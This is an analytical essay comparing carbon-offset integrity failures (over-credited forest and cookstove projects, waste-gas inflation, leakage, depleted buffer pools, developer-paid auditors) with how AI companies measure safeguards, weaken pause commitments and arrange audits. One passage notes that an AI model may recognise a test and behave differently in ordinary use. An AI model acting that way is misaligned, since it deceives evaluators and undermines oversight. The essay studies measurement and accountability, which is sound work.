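Verra preferred the third study, an earlier one led by Guizar-Coutiño. It called the study moderately reliable and pointed out that the projects had cut deforestation by 47% in their first five years. But Probst and colleagues calculated an achievement ratio of 42% from the same study, which implies that more than half the credits were not real.

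Verra's newer method draws baselines from deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province. Verra argues that this reduces the risk of over-crediting and that critics are asking for perfect foresight. It also says it updates the baselines every four to six years. Swinfield and colleagues welcome the change, partly because independent data providers now do the analysis. They would go further and issue credits only after comparing a project with similar unprotected forests over the same years. This would make a developer's income harder to predict. A project could protect its forest for five years and earn little because the forests around it survived too.

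### Cookstoves and favourable numbers

A cookstove project gives households stoves that burn less wood. Its credits depend on a chain of estimates, including how many households use the new stove, how many meals they cook on it and how much of the wood they save would have grown back anyway. In *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024) recalculated the savings of 51 projects in 25 countries and found that the projects had received 9.2 times as many credits as those savings justified.

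Much of the information comes from surveys that the developer runs. Under one rulebook, the standard survey question is whether a household used the new stove in the past week or month. If the household says yes, the project earns credits as if the household used the stove all the time for one or two years, minus a discount if the household also reports using the old one. People also tend to give the answers they think the surveyor wants.

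The projects reported that 86% of the stoves were in use and that their owners cooked 98% of meals on them. Field studies of similar projects found 58% and 52%. Multiplying each pair gives the share of possible meals cooked on the new stoves, which is 84% by the projects' figures and 30% by the field studies'. The projects' figures therefore overstate the use of the stoves nearly threefold. The largest error, however, was in their estimate of the share of wood that would not have grown back.

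Errors of this kind multiply, so a claim can be greatly overstated even if no single error is extreme. If a developer makes five estimates and each is 50% too high, the final claim is 7.6 times the true value.

Gill-Wiehl and colleagues replaced the survey answers with averages from other studies and did not visit the 51 projects, so their figures could be wrong for a particular project. A randomised trial in India, which Probst and colleagues include, gives their findings some support. It assigned 96 of 187 households a new stove and found no significant difference in how much wood the two groups used. Two-fifths of the households with a new stove had kept using the old one.

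The most accurate rulebook relied on meters or fuel sales instead of survey questions about stove use. Projects that used it still earned about 1.5 times as many credits as they should have.

### Making more waste gas in order to destroy it

HFC-23 and SF6 trap so much heat that destroying one tonne earns thousands of credits, which can be worth more than the destruction costs. Factories have little reason to destroy these gases unless someone pays them or the law requires it, so the projects are very likely to be additional. But the payments also gave the factories a reason to produce more of these waste gases.

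Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* (2015) reports that a chemical plant in Perm, Russia, generated more waste SF6 once it could earn credits for destroying it. Before the credits, the waste amounted to 2% of the SF6 the plant made for sale. From 2008 to 2010 it amounted to 16.9%. At the old rate, the plant would have had only 12% as much waste to destroy. Lambert Schneider, one of the researchers who uncovered this, estimated that Russian plants received between 28 and 33 million extra credits.

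Probst and colleagues report that two HFC-23 plants in the Clean Development Mechanism produced less waste gas during periods when they could not claim credits for it. The scheme's board later changed the rules, but most plants stopped issuing credits before the new rules applied to them.

The plant at Perm did destroy the gas, so an auditor who measured what went into its incinerator could have got every number right. The error was in the baseline, which managers could raise by running the plant differently.

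### Leakage

If a project pays one landowner to stop logging, a timber company can buy from another. Romm and colleagues cite research showing that this kind of leakage is typically above 70% and sometimes above 100%. At 70%, a project that saves 1,000 tonnes inside its boundary saves only 300 overall.

Developers usually deduct much less for leakage. Romm and colleagues describe a study of 86 forest projects in Colombia, Indonesia and Peru. Developers claimed no leakage at 29 of them, deducted a median of 6% at 28, and gave no data for the rest. California deducts 20%, although published studies of reduced logging in the United States support deducting 80% or more.

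The high estimates come mainly from commercial timber, where buyers can easily switch suppliers. Verra points out that the earlier Guizar-Coutiño study found little sign of deforestation moving to the land around the projects. That is reassuring about neighbouring farmers, but the study would not detect a timber company that switched to another region. Cookstove projects have less of this problem because they reduce demand for wood.

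### How an AI company could overstate a safeguard

Nobody appears to have calculated an achievement ratio for an AI safeguard, but the carbon cases suggest how its benefit could be overstated. AI developers have one advantage, because they can send the same requests to a model with its safeguards on and then off, whereas nobody can observe the same forest both with and without protection. It is harder to decide which comparison is relevant.

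A comparison with an unprotected model shows the combined effect of all the safeguards, so it is the wrong baseline for a claim about this year's improvements if last year's model already had most of them. The comparison also has the weakness that the Russian plants exploited. A developer whose unprotected model gives harmful answers to 60% of test requests can report a larger reduction than one whose model starts at 40%, even if both end at 2%.

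A company might instead compare its model with its rivals' models and argue that releasing it adds little danger. If five companies sell models that could give the same dangerous help, each can correctly claim that withdrawing its own would change very little. But if all five rely on that argument, none adds a safeguard, even though together they could remove most of the danger.

The developer usually chooses the test as well, including which requests to include, how persistent the testers are and what counts as a harmful answer. As with cookstoves, several slightly generous choices can add up to a large overstatement of the benefit without anyone lying.

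A company can also change a threshold after seeing the results. Suppose a safety framework requires stronger security when a model gives "significant" help to novices. In a trial on a harmless stand-in task, novices with the model do 30% better than novices with a search engine. If the company decides only then that "significant" means 50%, the model passes and the stronger security isn't required. A forest developer who tries several approved methods and submits the most generous result does much the same.

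AI risk can leak too. A company that delays a release may keep using the model internally. The public can't misuse it, but someone could still steal the weights, and the model could do damage inside the company's systems. Risk can also move to other developers. If a model refuses 100 people and 70 of them get the same help elsewhere, the safeguard has prevented 30 cases, though the company recorded 100 refusals. This leakage shrinks as other developers add safeguards, so a measure that achieves little on its own may achieve more later.

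### A hypothetical example: from 38 points to 4

Suppose a company announces that its new safeguards have cut harmful answers by 38 percentage points. In its tests, an unprotected version of its model gave harmful answers to 40% of requests, and the new release did so for 2%. An independent group then writes its own requests, tries harder to get around the safeguards and also tests the company's previous release. All the figures are invented.

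| Share of requests with a harmful answer | Company's test | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| Model with no safeguards | 40% | 55% |
| Previous release, with the older safeguards | 9% | 22% |
| New release | 2% | 18% |
| **Fall compared with no safeguards** | **38 points** | **37 points** |
| **Fall compared with the previous release** | **7 points** | **4 points** |

The independent group found an improvement of 4 points, about 11% of the 38 points the company had claimed. Most of the difference comes from the baseline. A tougher test that kept the company's baseline would have shown an improvement of 37 points and seemed to confirm the claim.

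The company's figure of 38 points is a badly misleading description of what the new safeguards added, though it would be a reasonable estimate of the difference between having safeguards and having none. A customer deciding whether to use the model may care more about the 18% of harmful answers that remain under serious pressure, compared with the 2% the company reported.

Even the 4-point difference may be due to chance. If the independent group sent each model a separate random set of 500 requests, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points. With 2,000 requests each, it would be about 2.5 points, small enough for a 4-point difference to show that the new safeguards had some effect.

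### Why AI has no tonne

AI risks have no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide. Nobody knows how many blocked fraud attempts equal one blocked attempt to make a weapon, or how to weigh either against better protection for model weights. A company could assign points to each, but the total would depend mostly on how it assigned them.

The worst outcomes are also rare. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The chance of five years without a disaster is 95% without the safeguard and 98% with it, so five such years are almost no evidence of whether it works. Testing has a similar limit. If a safeguard holds in 1,000 random attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar attempts. Determined attackers don't choose their attempts at random, so the real rate could be higher.

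An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently in ordinary use. Cookstove researchers have a similar problem, because households may use the new stove more while project staff are visiting to weigh their fuel. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues reduced the usage figures from such visits by up to 53% to allow for this. Nobody has a comparable correction for AI models, and one that worked for one model might not work for the next.

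Outsiders can still measure narrower things, provided they keep them separate:

- how often a model gives harmful answers to a set of requests that the developer has not seen;
- how many hours skilled testers need to get past a safeguard;
- how much better novices do on a harmless stand-in task with the model than without it;
- how long the company takes to fix a weakness after someone reports it;
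- how often the safeguards block legitimate requests, since a model that refuses everything would do well on the first measure.

The cookstove projects that metered their fuel made the most accurate claims, which suggests adding records of real use to these tests. An AI company could let an outside group check a random sample of conversations, with private details removed. That would give a fair estimate of common failures but would probably miss rare ones. For tests before release, the company can publish the comparison model, scoring rules and pass mark before anyone runs the tests, so that it can't choose a more flattering baseline after seeing the results.

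## Commitments that are weakened, missed or withdrawn

A company can drop a promise after three years even if the promise changed its conduct and the company measured the benefit honestly. Climate researchers have studied this problem and a similar one in forests, where a fire can release carbon long after a registry has issued credits for storing it.

### What became of the targets for 2020

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) tracked 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020, using data from CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental reports from companies. Of these, 633 reported meeting the target and 88 reported missing it. The other 320, or 31%, either stopped reporting on the target or moved it to a later date.

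In 2017 the airline Finnair promised to cut its carbon intensity by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). In 2020, its financial statements didn't mention that target. The company had two new targets: to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

Among companies that reported a result, only 12% had missed their targets. But another 320 companies' targets had disappeared. The researchers could check 117 of these companies, because they had promised to cut their total emissions, and 63% of the 117 would have missed. If that share held for all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies fell short, more than three times the number that reported it. That is a guess, since the other 203 companies may differ from those 117. The pandemic also cut many companies'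 emissions in 2020, which probably helped some reach targets they would otherwise have missed.

The failures drew little attention. The same researchers read the sustainability reports of 78 of the 88 companies that failed, according to *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of an earlier draft. Only 26 companies acknowledged that they had fallen short, 16 of them explicitly, and none issued a press release about it. Journalists covered three of the failures, all at companies that had already admitted them.

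The researchers found no significant reaction from investors, and no significant change in the companies' environmental scores or the tone of their press coverage. With only 88 failures, they could have missed a small effect. However, the scores and the tone of coverage improved significantly when companies announced the targets. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target even if it later missed it, with little penalty for the failure.

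Outsiders can't easily check which companies' targets disappeared. The researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the companies, and CDP has removed the limited public search it once offered.

### Missed deadlines at the Science Based Targets initiative

A company can join the SBTi by promising to set a target, and then has 24 months to do so. Until early 2023, the SBTi removed companies that missed this deadline from its public list. *A Dynamic View on Science-Based Targets* notes that they also disappeared from the data file that researchers download. If 100 companies promised to set targets and 30 never did, the file would eventually show only the 70 that did.

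Under a policy that took effect on 31 January 2023, such companies stay on the list with the label "Commitment Removed" until the SBTi approves their targets. SBTi's *Statement on the end of the Commitment Compliance Policy grace period* (2023) calls this a "major disincentive" to making commitments without acting on them. The label made failures easier to count. edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges* reports that 239 companies in one SBTi campaign had their net-zero commitments removed, including Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble. Nearly 60% of the 239 still had nearer-term targets, so the label didn't mean they had given up on cutting emissions. The same label also covered companies that withdrew and companies that were late. The SBTi was due to replace its statuses in September 2026 with more detailed ones that include reasons, according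 to its August notice (SBTi, 2026).

Under the SBTi's new standard, a company that misses its target sets a new one. According to Beveridge & Diamond, the new target must generally use the most recent year with full data as its baseline. Suppose a company promised to cut its emissions from 100,000 tonnes to 50,000 but only reached 80,000. Its next target would start from 80,000. The SBTi expects new targets to address such gaps, but a reader who sees only the new target won't know that the company missed the last one by 30,000 tonnes.

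### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 with UN backing and closed in 2025. Its members, who numbered nearly 150 at its peak, promised to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

The six largest American banks left the Net Zero Banking Alliance between December 2024 and early January 2025, just before Donald Trump took office, and Canada's biggest banks followed within weeks. On 15 April the remaining members announced that they had voted to loosen the rules. Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals* reports that banks are now only "recommended" to set targets, where the old guidance said they "shall". The goal changed from limiting warming to 1.5 degrees to "well below 2 degrees, striving for 1.5".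 The alliance's chair hoped the changes would attract more banks. Triodos, a Dutch bank that markets itself as sustainable, left the same day and called the new rules "watered down".

Banks kept leaving after the alliance loosened its rules. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left during the summer, and on 3 October the members voted to close the alliance immediately (ESG Dive, 2025). The target-setting guidance is still online, but a new version no longer mentions the alliance or its signatories.

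Some American lawmakers had alleged that membership in the alliance broke antitrust law, according to Reuters' *UN-backed net-zero banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The timing of the first departures suggests that politics mattered a great deal, although some banks may have welcomed an excuse to leave. AI companies that agreed with each other to delay their models might face similar allegations.

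The vote on the weaker rules was secret, so outsiders could not tell which banks had supported them. A bank that left the group could also keep its own climate target. A record of commitments should therefore list a company's own promise separately from its membership of a group.

### Buffer pools and California's fires

Carbon markets use buffer pools to cover promises that fail through bad luck. A buffer pool is a reserve of credits that forest projects hand over and cannot sell. When fire or disease releases carbon from a credited forest, the scheme cancels one reserve credit for each tonne lost. Suppose a project earns 100,000 credits and gives 15,000 to the pool. If a fire then releases 40,000 tonnes, the pool cancels 40,000 credits, 25,000 of which came from other projects. Buyers' credits remain valid as long as the pool doesn't run out.

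California's buffer pool for forest carbon offsets is supposed to cover losses for 100 years. Projects contribute 2–4% of their credits for fire risk, 3% for disease and insects, 3% for other natural disasters and 1–9% for financial risks such as bankruptcy (Badgley et al., 2022, *California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*). The state uses the same fire ratings for wet forests in New York as for dry ones in the West, and makes no allowance for climate change. Badgley and colleagues knew of no published analysis that justified the numbers.

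By January 2022, projects had contributed 31 million credits to the reserve, about 6 million of them to cover fire. Badgley and colleagues used official loss reports for two fires and satellite maps for the rest, and estimated that carbon losses from fires already equaled between 5.7 and 6.8 million credits. In less than ten years, fires had used up at least 95% of the credits meant to cover fire losses for a century.

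The pool as a whole has not run out, because credits set aside for other risks can also cover fire losses. But fires had consumed almost 40% of it by September 2025, according to *California's forest offset program has a reporting problem* (Badgley, 2025). In July 2026 fire burned more than half of a project in Oregon, which will probably remove another 500,000 credits from the pool, or about 2% of what remains. *Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks* (Wu, Badgley and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the pool of the largest forest programme in the contiguous United States is too small by a factor of 6.3 (plausible range 2.2 to 8).

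Slow reporting hides some of the damage. Project owners have 23 months to report a loss. A large fire burned one Oregon project in 2020, and five years later neither the owner nor the state had published the result. The state reported 28.3 million credits in the pool. Badgley calculates that including the fire would lower that figure by about 10%.

The pool doesn't cover deliberate losses. According to The Climate Trust, a landowner who cuts down too many trees or ends the project early has to replace the credits. Koblensky Varela (2023) reports in *California approves intentional reversal of over 100k compliance offsets* that one project in Virginia had to hand over more than 100,000 credits for this reason.

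### How AI companies changed their promises to halt

Four of the largest AI developers promised in Seoul to hold back models that were too risky, but they have since published terms that leave them more room to continue. The AI Safety Index, a scorecard of AI companies, has also reported this weakening.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | September 2023: pause training if safety measures can't keep up | February 2026: delay if it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards and it does not |
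| **OpenAI** | December 2023: release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and stop developing any rated "critical" | April 2025: release "high" capability models with adequate safeguards; may adjust the requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| **Google DeepMind** | May 2024: put a model on hold, or take other protective steps, if safeguards aren't ready | February 2025: adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
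| **Meta** | May 2024: the Seoul promise | February 2025: stop development if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the risk |

Anthropic made the clearest change. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which PC Gamer quotes, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. In October 2024 the company still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0, published as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), turned many of the requirements into industry-wide recommendations, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

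Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. In exchange, the company promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to set public safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments".

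Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw this as a broken promise, and he asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, so readers knew it could change, but a promise to pause is of little use if the company can withdraw it when pausing becomes costly.

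OpenAI said it would use its own exception to relax a requirement only after confirming that the risks had changed and publicly announcing the adjustment, and that it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It also kept a rule to halt development of models with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for no longer requiring safety tests of every fine-tuned version of a model (one given further training for a particular use) and for leaving this out of its list of changes.

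Google DeepMind reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless every leading developer adopts them. Guarding the weights of one model, for example, achieves less if anyone can download an equally dangerous one. Meta's threshold also depends on other companies. A model meets it only if it would "uniquely" enable an attack, which it can't do if people could carry out the same attack with another company's model. Meta's duty to stop therefore weakens as rivals' models improve.

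### Should a promise to stop depend on competitors?

The best argument for such conditions is that pausing alone may do harm. Apart from any leakage, a company that cuts its emissions by a tonne helps the climate whether or not its rivals do the same, but a careful AI company that pauses may only hand its customers and influence to a careless one. A narrow promise that a company will keep may also be worth more than a broad one it will drop under pressure. Conditions can encourage cooperation too, since a company that fears being the only one to pause may agree to do so if everyone else does.

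But the conditions can remove most of the promise. Anthropic's version 3.0 requires a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such a case, and it must delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither situation applies if even one close competitor is careless.

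This matters more as the number of rivals grows. Suppose four companies are close behind, and each has an 80% chance of meeting the safety standard, independently of the others. The chance that all four meet it is 41%. If each has a 50% chance, the chance that all four do falls to 6%.

Anthropic also has to judge its rivals from the outside, and admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. If every company adopts the same condition and starts with weak safeguards, each can wait for the others to improve without breaking a promise. To end the waiting, one company has to move first, or an outside body has to confirm that they are all ready to stop together.

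Semafor reports that an Anthropic board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. Competitive pressure was the most predictable reason for wanting to skip a pause, so a promise that lapses under that pressure loses much of its purpose. The case for making the promise conditional is strong if a lone pause would be useless or harmful, but a company that relies on that argument should have to publish its evidence about its rivals at the time.

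### Scoring a promise before its trigger

A promise to stop at a danger threshold can't count as kept until a model reaches the threshold. Suppose ten companies make this promise. Seven never build a model that reaches the threshold, one builds one and stops, one builds one and carries on, and one deletes the promise shortly before its model gets there. A reviewer who counts the first seven promises as kept would report eight successes out of ten, but only one of the three companies that faced the decision kept its promise. The reviewer should record the first seven as untested.

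Anthropic has acted on one safety commitment under a real test and withdrawn another. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold. It later withdrew its promise to pause, by its own account before the situation that would make a pause costly had arisen. An audit should record that promise as "withdrawn before trigger", which is worse than untested but different from reaching the threshold and carrying on.

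Reviewers can still check whether a company is prepared to keep its promise.

- **A measurable trigger.** Two people with the same test results should agree on whether the model has reached the threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one. After publication, readers pointed out that this might mean either faster progress in AI capabilities or more productive researchers. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the first. That helped, but measuring it still takes a lot of judgement.
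- **A named decision-maker.** The policy should give the office that decides and the deadline for deciding. Anthropic does well on the first point. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing.
- **A rehearsed procedure.** The company could pretend that a test has just come back positive and time how long its staff take to stop a training run, restrict access to the model and tell customers. Anthropic's 2024 policy promised exercises that included pausing training. The governance commitments in version 3.0 do not mention them.

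A rehearsal shows that a company is able to stop, but not that it would do so if stopping cost a billion dollars. Rehearsal results should therefore be reported separately, as a measure of readiness. If they counted towards a score for promises kept, a company that had only rehearsed stopping could look as reliable as one that had stopped.

### A dated ledger of versions

To know whether a company weakened a promise, someone has to keep the old text. A ledger should record each version's date, the exact words that changed, the reason the company gave and whether any model was close to the threshold at the time. Here are five entries from Anthropic's history.

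| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Extended the testing interval from three months to six | Weaker |
| May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thefts that ASL-3 security must prevent | Weaker |
| February 2026 | Replaced the promise to pause with conditions tied to competitors | Weaker |
| February 2026 | Added regular public risk reports | Stronger |
| April 2026 | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers | Stronger |

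The dates of these changes help in judging them. Anthropic extended the testing interval after finishing one round of tests three days late. It disclosed the delay and argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It narrowed the security standard eight days before applying ASL-3 to a model for the first time. The company said the excluded insiders mattered little to the risks in question. That may be right, but a change so close to the deadline deserves more scrutiny than the same change a year earlier.

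Anthropic has made this history easy to reconstruct by keeping old versions online and explaining each update. For several small updates, it also publishes a redline, a copy with the changes marked. As of May 2026, though, its list showed no redline for version 2.0 or 3.0, the two largest rewrites, so a reviewer has to compare those texts with the earlier versions line by line.

The ledger should record how a company changed a commitment separately from the effect of the change. An open revision comes with a date, a reason and the old text. In an unannounced change, the company edits the wording without listing the edit, as Adler said OpenAI had done. In a silent deletion, the promise disappears, as hundreds of 2020 climate targets did. Anthropic should get credit for being open about dropping its promise to pause, but it still dropped the promise. If reviewers punished open revisions as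 harshly as silent deletions, companies would have less reason to announce their revisions.

Companies shouldn't be the only ones keeping a record of their commitments. An outside group could save weekly copies of every safety framework, along with the web pages and blog posts where companies make promises that never appear in the formal policy, and use software to flag changes. This would cost very little. California's SB 53 helps with the frameworks themselves, since it requires large developers to publish any material change and their justification within 30 days.

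### What could serve as a buffer pool?

AI companies have no reserve of extra safety that can make up for a failed commitment. An extra tonne of carbon stored in Oregon can replace one lost in California, but one company's good security can't undo the theft of another company's model.

A safety margin is the closest equivalent. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give warning well before a model reached a danger threshold. The company dropped the specific figure in 2024, saying the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right margin. California's experience suggests this concern was reasonable, since a precise number with little evidence behind it can give false confidence. But uncertainty about how large the margin should be is a reason to make it larger, and to revise it as evidence comes in.

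A company could also give 90 days' notice before weakening a promise, so that customers, staff and legislators could respond while the old promise still applied. It could make exceptions for urgent security fixes. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a change on the day the change takes effect.

A company could also place a deposit with an independent trustee and lose it if it weakened a promise before an agreed date. The deposit would have to be larger than the gain from breaking the promise. For example, a $50 million deposit would not deter a company that stood to gain $300 million by launching three months early. A deposit can only discourage a company from breaking its word, because losing the money would not repair the harm from a dangerous model.

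A shared fund for the whole industry would have the same weakness as California's pool. Insurance works best when losses are unrelated, but a hot, dry summer can burn many forests at once, and a race between AI companies would put pressure on all their commitments together. California's rule for deliberate losses is a better model. A landowner who chooses to cut down the trees must replace the credits. A similar rule could require an AI company that chooses to drop a safeguard to put an equally strong one in place beforehand.

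## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Checking a forest's carbon or a safety framework's version history is only useful if the auditor is willing to report bad news. Carbon project developers choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who rejects most of a project's credits can expect to lose that client, and perhaps others who hear about it.

### Twenty-one auditors out of thirty-three

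Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Cynthia Giles, a former senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, argue against this arrangement in *Third-Party Auditing Cannot Guarantee Carbon Offset Credibility* (2025). They started with 95 Verra projects already known to have overstated their benefits. Either Verra had acknowledged each overstatement or peer-reviewed research had found it, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper*. The projects protected forests, handed out cookstoves or changed how farmers grow rice.

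Auditors had examined the 95 projects 305 times. Of the 33 Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024, 21 (64%) had worked on at least one of the projects. Coglianese and Giles conclude that the structure of the market is at fault, rather than a few careless firms.

They describe two ways the structure could bias an audit. The first is money, since the auditor wants to be hired again. Giles told the climate news outlet Drilled that an auditor can't tell a developer that 80% of its credits are undeserved, because "that auditing firm would not be hired by anyone again". The second is that even honest people tend to read ambiguous evidence in a client's favour, mostly without realising it.

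Carbon audits leave a lot of room for this second bias. Giles counted more than 100 judgments by auditors in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). If an auditor let twenty of those judgments each inflate the number of credits by 3%, compounding, the project would end up with 81% too many credits, although a reviewer would find little to object to in any single judgment.

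Auditors also have a narrower job than buyers may think. Danny Cullenward, a climate economist, told Drilled that an auditor only has to check whether a project followed the registry's rules, not whether the developer's claims make sense. The auditors' trade association similarly argued, in a reply to Coglianese and Giles, that the body that runs the programme is responsible for the integrity of credits.

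Part of the case against developer-paid audits is weakened by the fact that much of the over-crediting in forest projects came from rulebooks that let developers choose an unsuitable reference area. Even an unbiased auditor would have had to approve many of the resulting baselines, so changing how auditors were paid would not have fixed them. That change would have been more likely to help with the cookstove surveys, where auditors could have questioned whether households used the stoves as much as developers reported.

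### Verra's reply

Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* accused Coglianese and Giles of working backwards from a conclusion. The registry pointed out that the 95 projects made up less than 4% of the 2,485 it had registered, and that only four auditors had done most of the validations in which problems were found. Many of the cookstove projects belonged to a company whose former chief executive faces criminal charges for fraud, and Verra thought it unfair to blame auditors for that. It had suspended the four auditors involved in the 37 rice projects, and it cited this as evidence that its oversight works.

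Verra also defended having developers pay for their own audits. Companies pay for their own financial audits and food safety inspections too, it argued, and asked, "Who else would?" In its view, oversight of the auditors matters more than who pays them. Every auditor needs outside accreditation, Verra's staff review each audit before issuing credits, and Verra has scored auditors' performance since 2024. It said its reviewers frequently find problems, but gave no figures.

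Coglianese and Giles answered both Verra and the auditors' association in statements that REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* reprints. They argued that it doesn't matter for their purposes whether fraud, error or a bad assumption caused the over-crediting, because the auditors signed off in every case. They also noted that Verra's own fees give it a reason not to push auditors too hard. They said they had never presented the 95 projects as typical, and had wanted to know whether a few auditors were behind the worst cases or many were.

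The 64% figure is only a partial answer to that question, because an auditor that does more audits is more likely to appear in any list of failures. Suppose one firm does 200 audits and gets 1% of them badly wrong, while another does five and gets 20% wrong. The first firm is more careful, but it has an 87% chance of at least one bad audit, compared with 67% for the second. Counting firms with at least one failure is therefore a poor way to measure how often auditors fail.

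Verra's figures have the same gap. Four firms may account for most of the bad validations because they do most of the validations. The 4% figure is not the failure rate either, since nobody has examined most of the other 2,390 projects as closely. To find out, researchers would need to recheck a random sample of audits, including ones nobody suspects. It would help if standard setters required disclosure of failed verifications and of repeat business between auditors and clients, as Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) recommends.

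Companies in many industries pick and pay their own financial auditors, but this doesn't show that the arrangement produces accurate reports either. To find out, someone has to change who picks and pays the auditor and measure whether the accuracy of the reports changes.

### The Gujarat experiment

Four economists did this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since the 1990s its more polluting factories have had to submit yearly environmental audits. An auditor visits the plant, measures its air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator, which can order the plant to close. As in the carbon market, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

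Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the regulator for two years and proceeded as follows:

1. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them into a new system. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their auditors.
2. In the new system, they assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
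3. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever the report said. The fee was also higher than the usual market price.
4. A separate technical team went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
5. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit.

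The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the plants in the old system. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, that would move an average plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of punishment by the regulator.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully in the new one. This is better evidence for Coglianese and Giles's argument than their list of failures, because it shows the same people reporting differently under different incentives.

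However, the experiment can't show which change improved the audits. The auditors in the new system had no client to please, earned more per audit and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Any one of these might have been enough. The bonus came a year after the other changes, but its effect is also hard to isolate, because by then auditors had had a year to learn that the back-checks were real. Testing assignment, payment, back-checks and bonuses separately and in every combination would have meant splitting the plants into sixteen groups of about thirty, too small for reliable results.

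Anyone who wants to copy only part of the scheme needs to know which part produced most of the improvement. If it was back-checks, a carbon registry could let developers keep paying auditors and recheck more of the auditors' work. But back-checks alone would help much less if most of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random.

Gujarat also had an advantage that carbon markets lack, because a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and compare its reading with the first. In a protected forest, a second team can recount the trees but can't measure how many would have disappeared without the project. Back-checks would therefore be more useful for verifying claims about stove use than for verifying forest baselines.

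The registry Isometric has adopted part of the idea. It chooses and pays the auditors itself, and the buyers of credits pay Isometric. This removes the developer's hold over the auditor, but buyers also have reasons to want credits to be plentiful. Giles told Drilled that she values the model less as a solution than as an admission by insiders that the conflict of interest is real.

### The White House Accord

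AI companies are now about to hire auditors of their own. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, are not among the six. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

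1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as they should, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and any unintended access to technical systems;
2. an internal team with the power to make sure those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
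4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and sees that the company acts on them.

The signatories added that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. For now the Accord is voluntary. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

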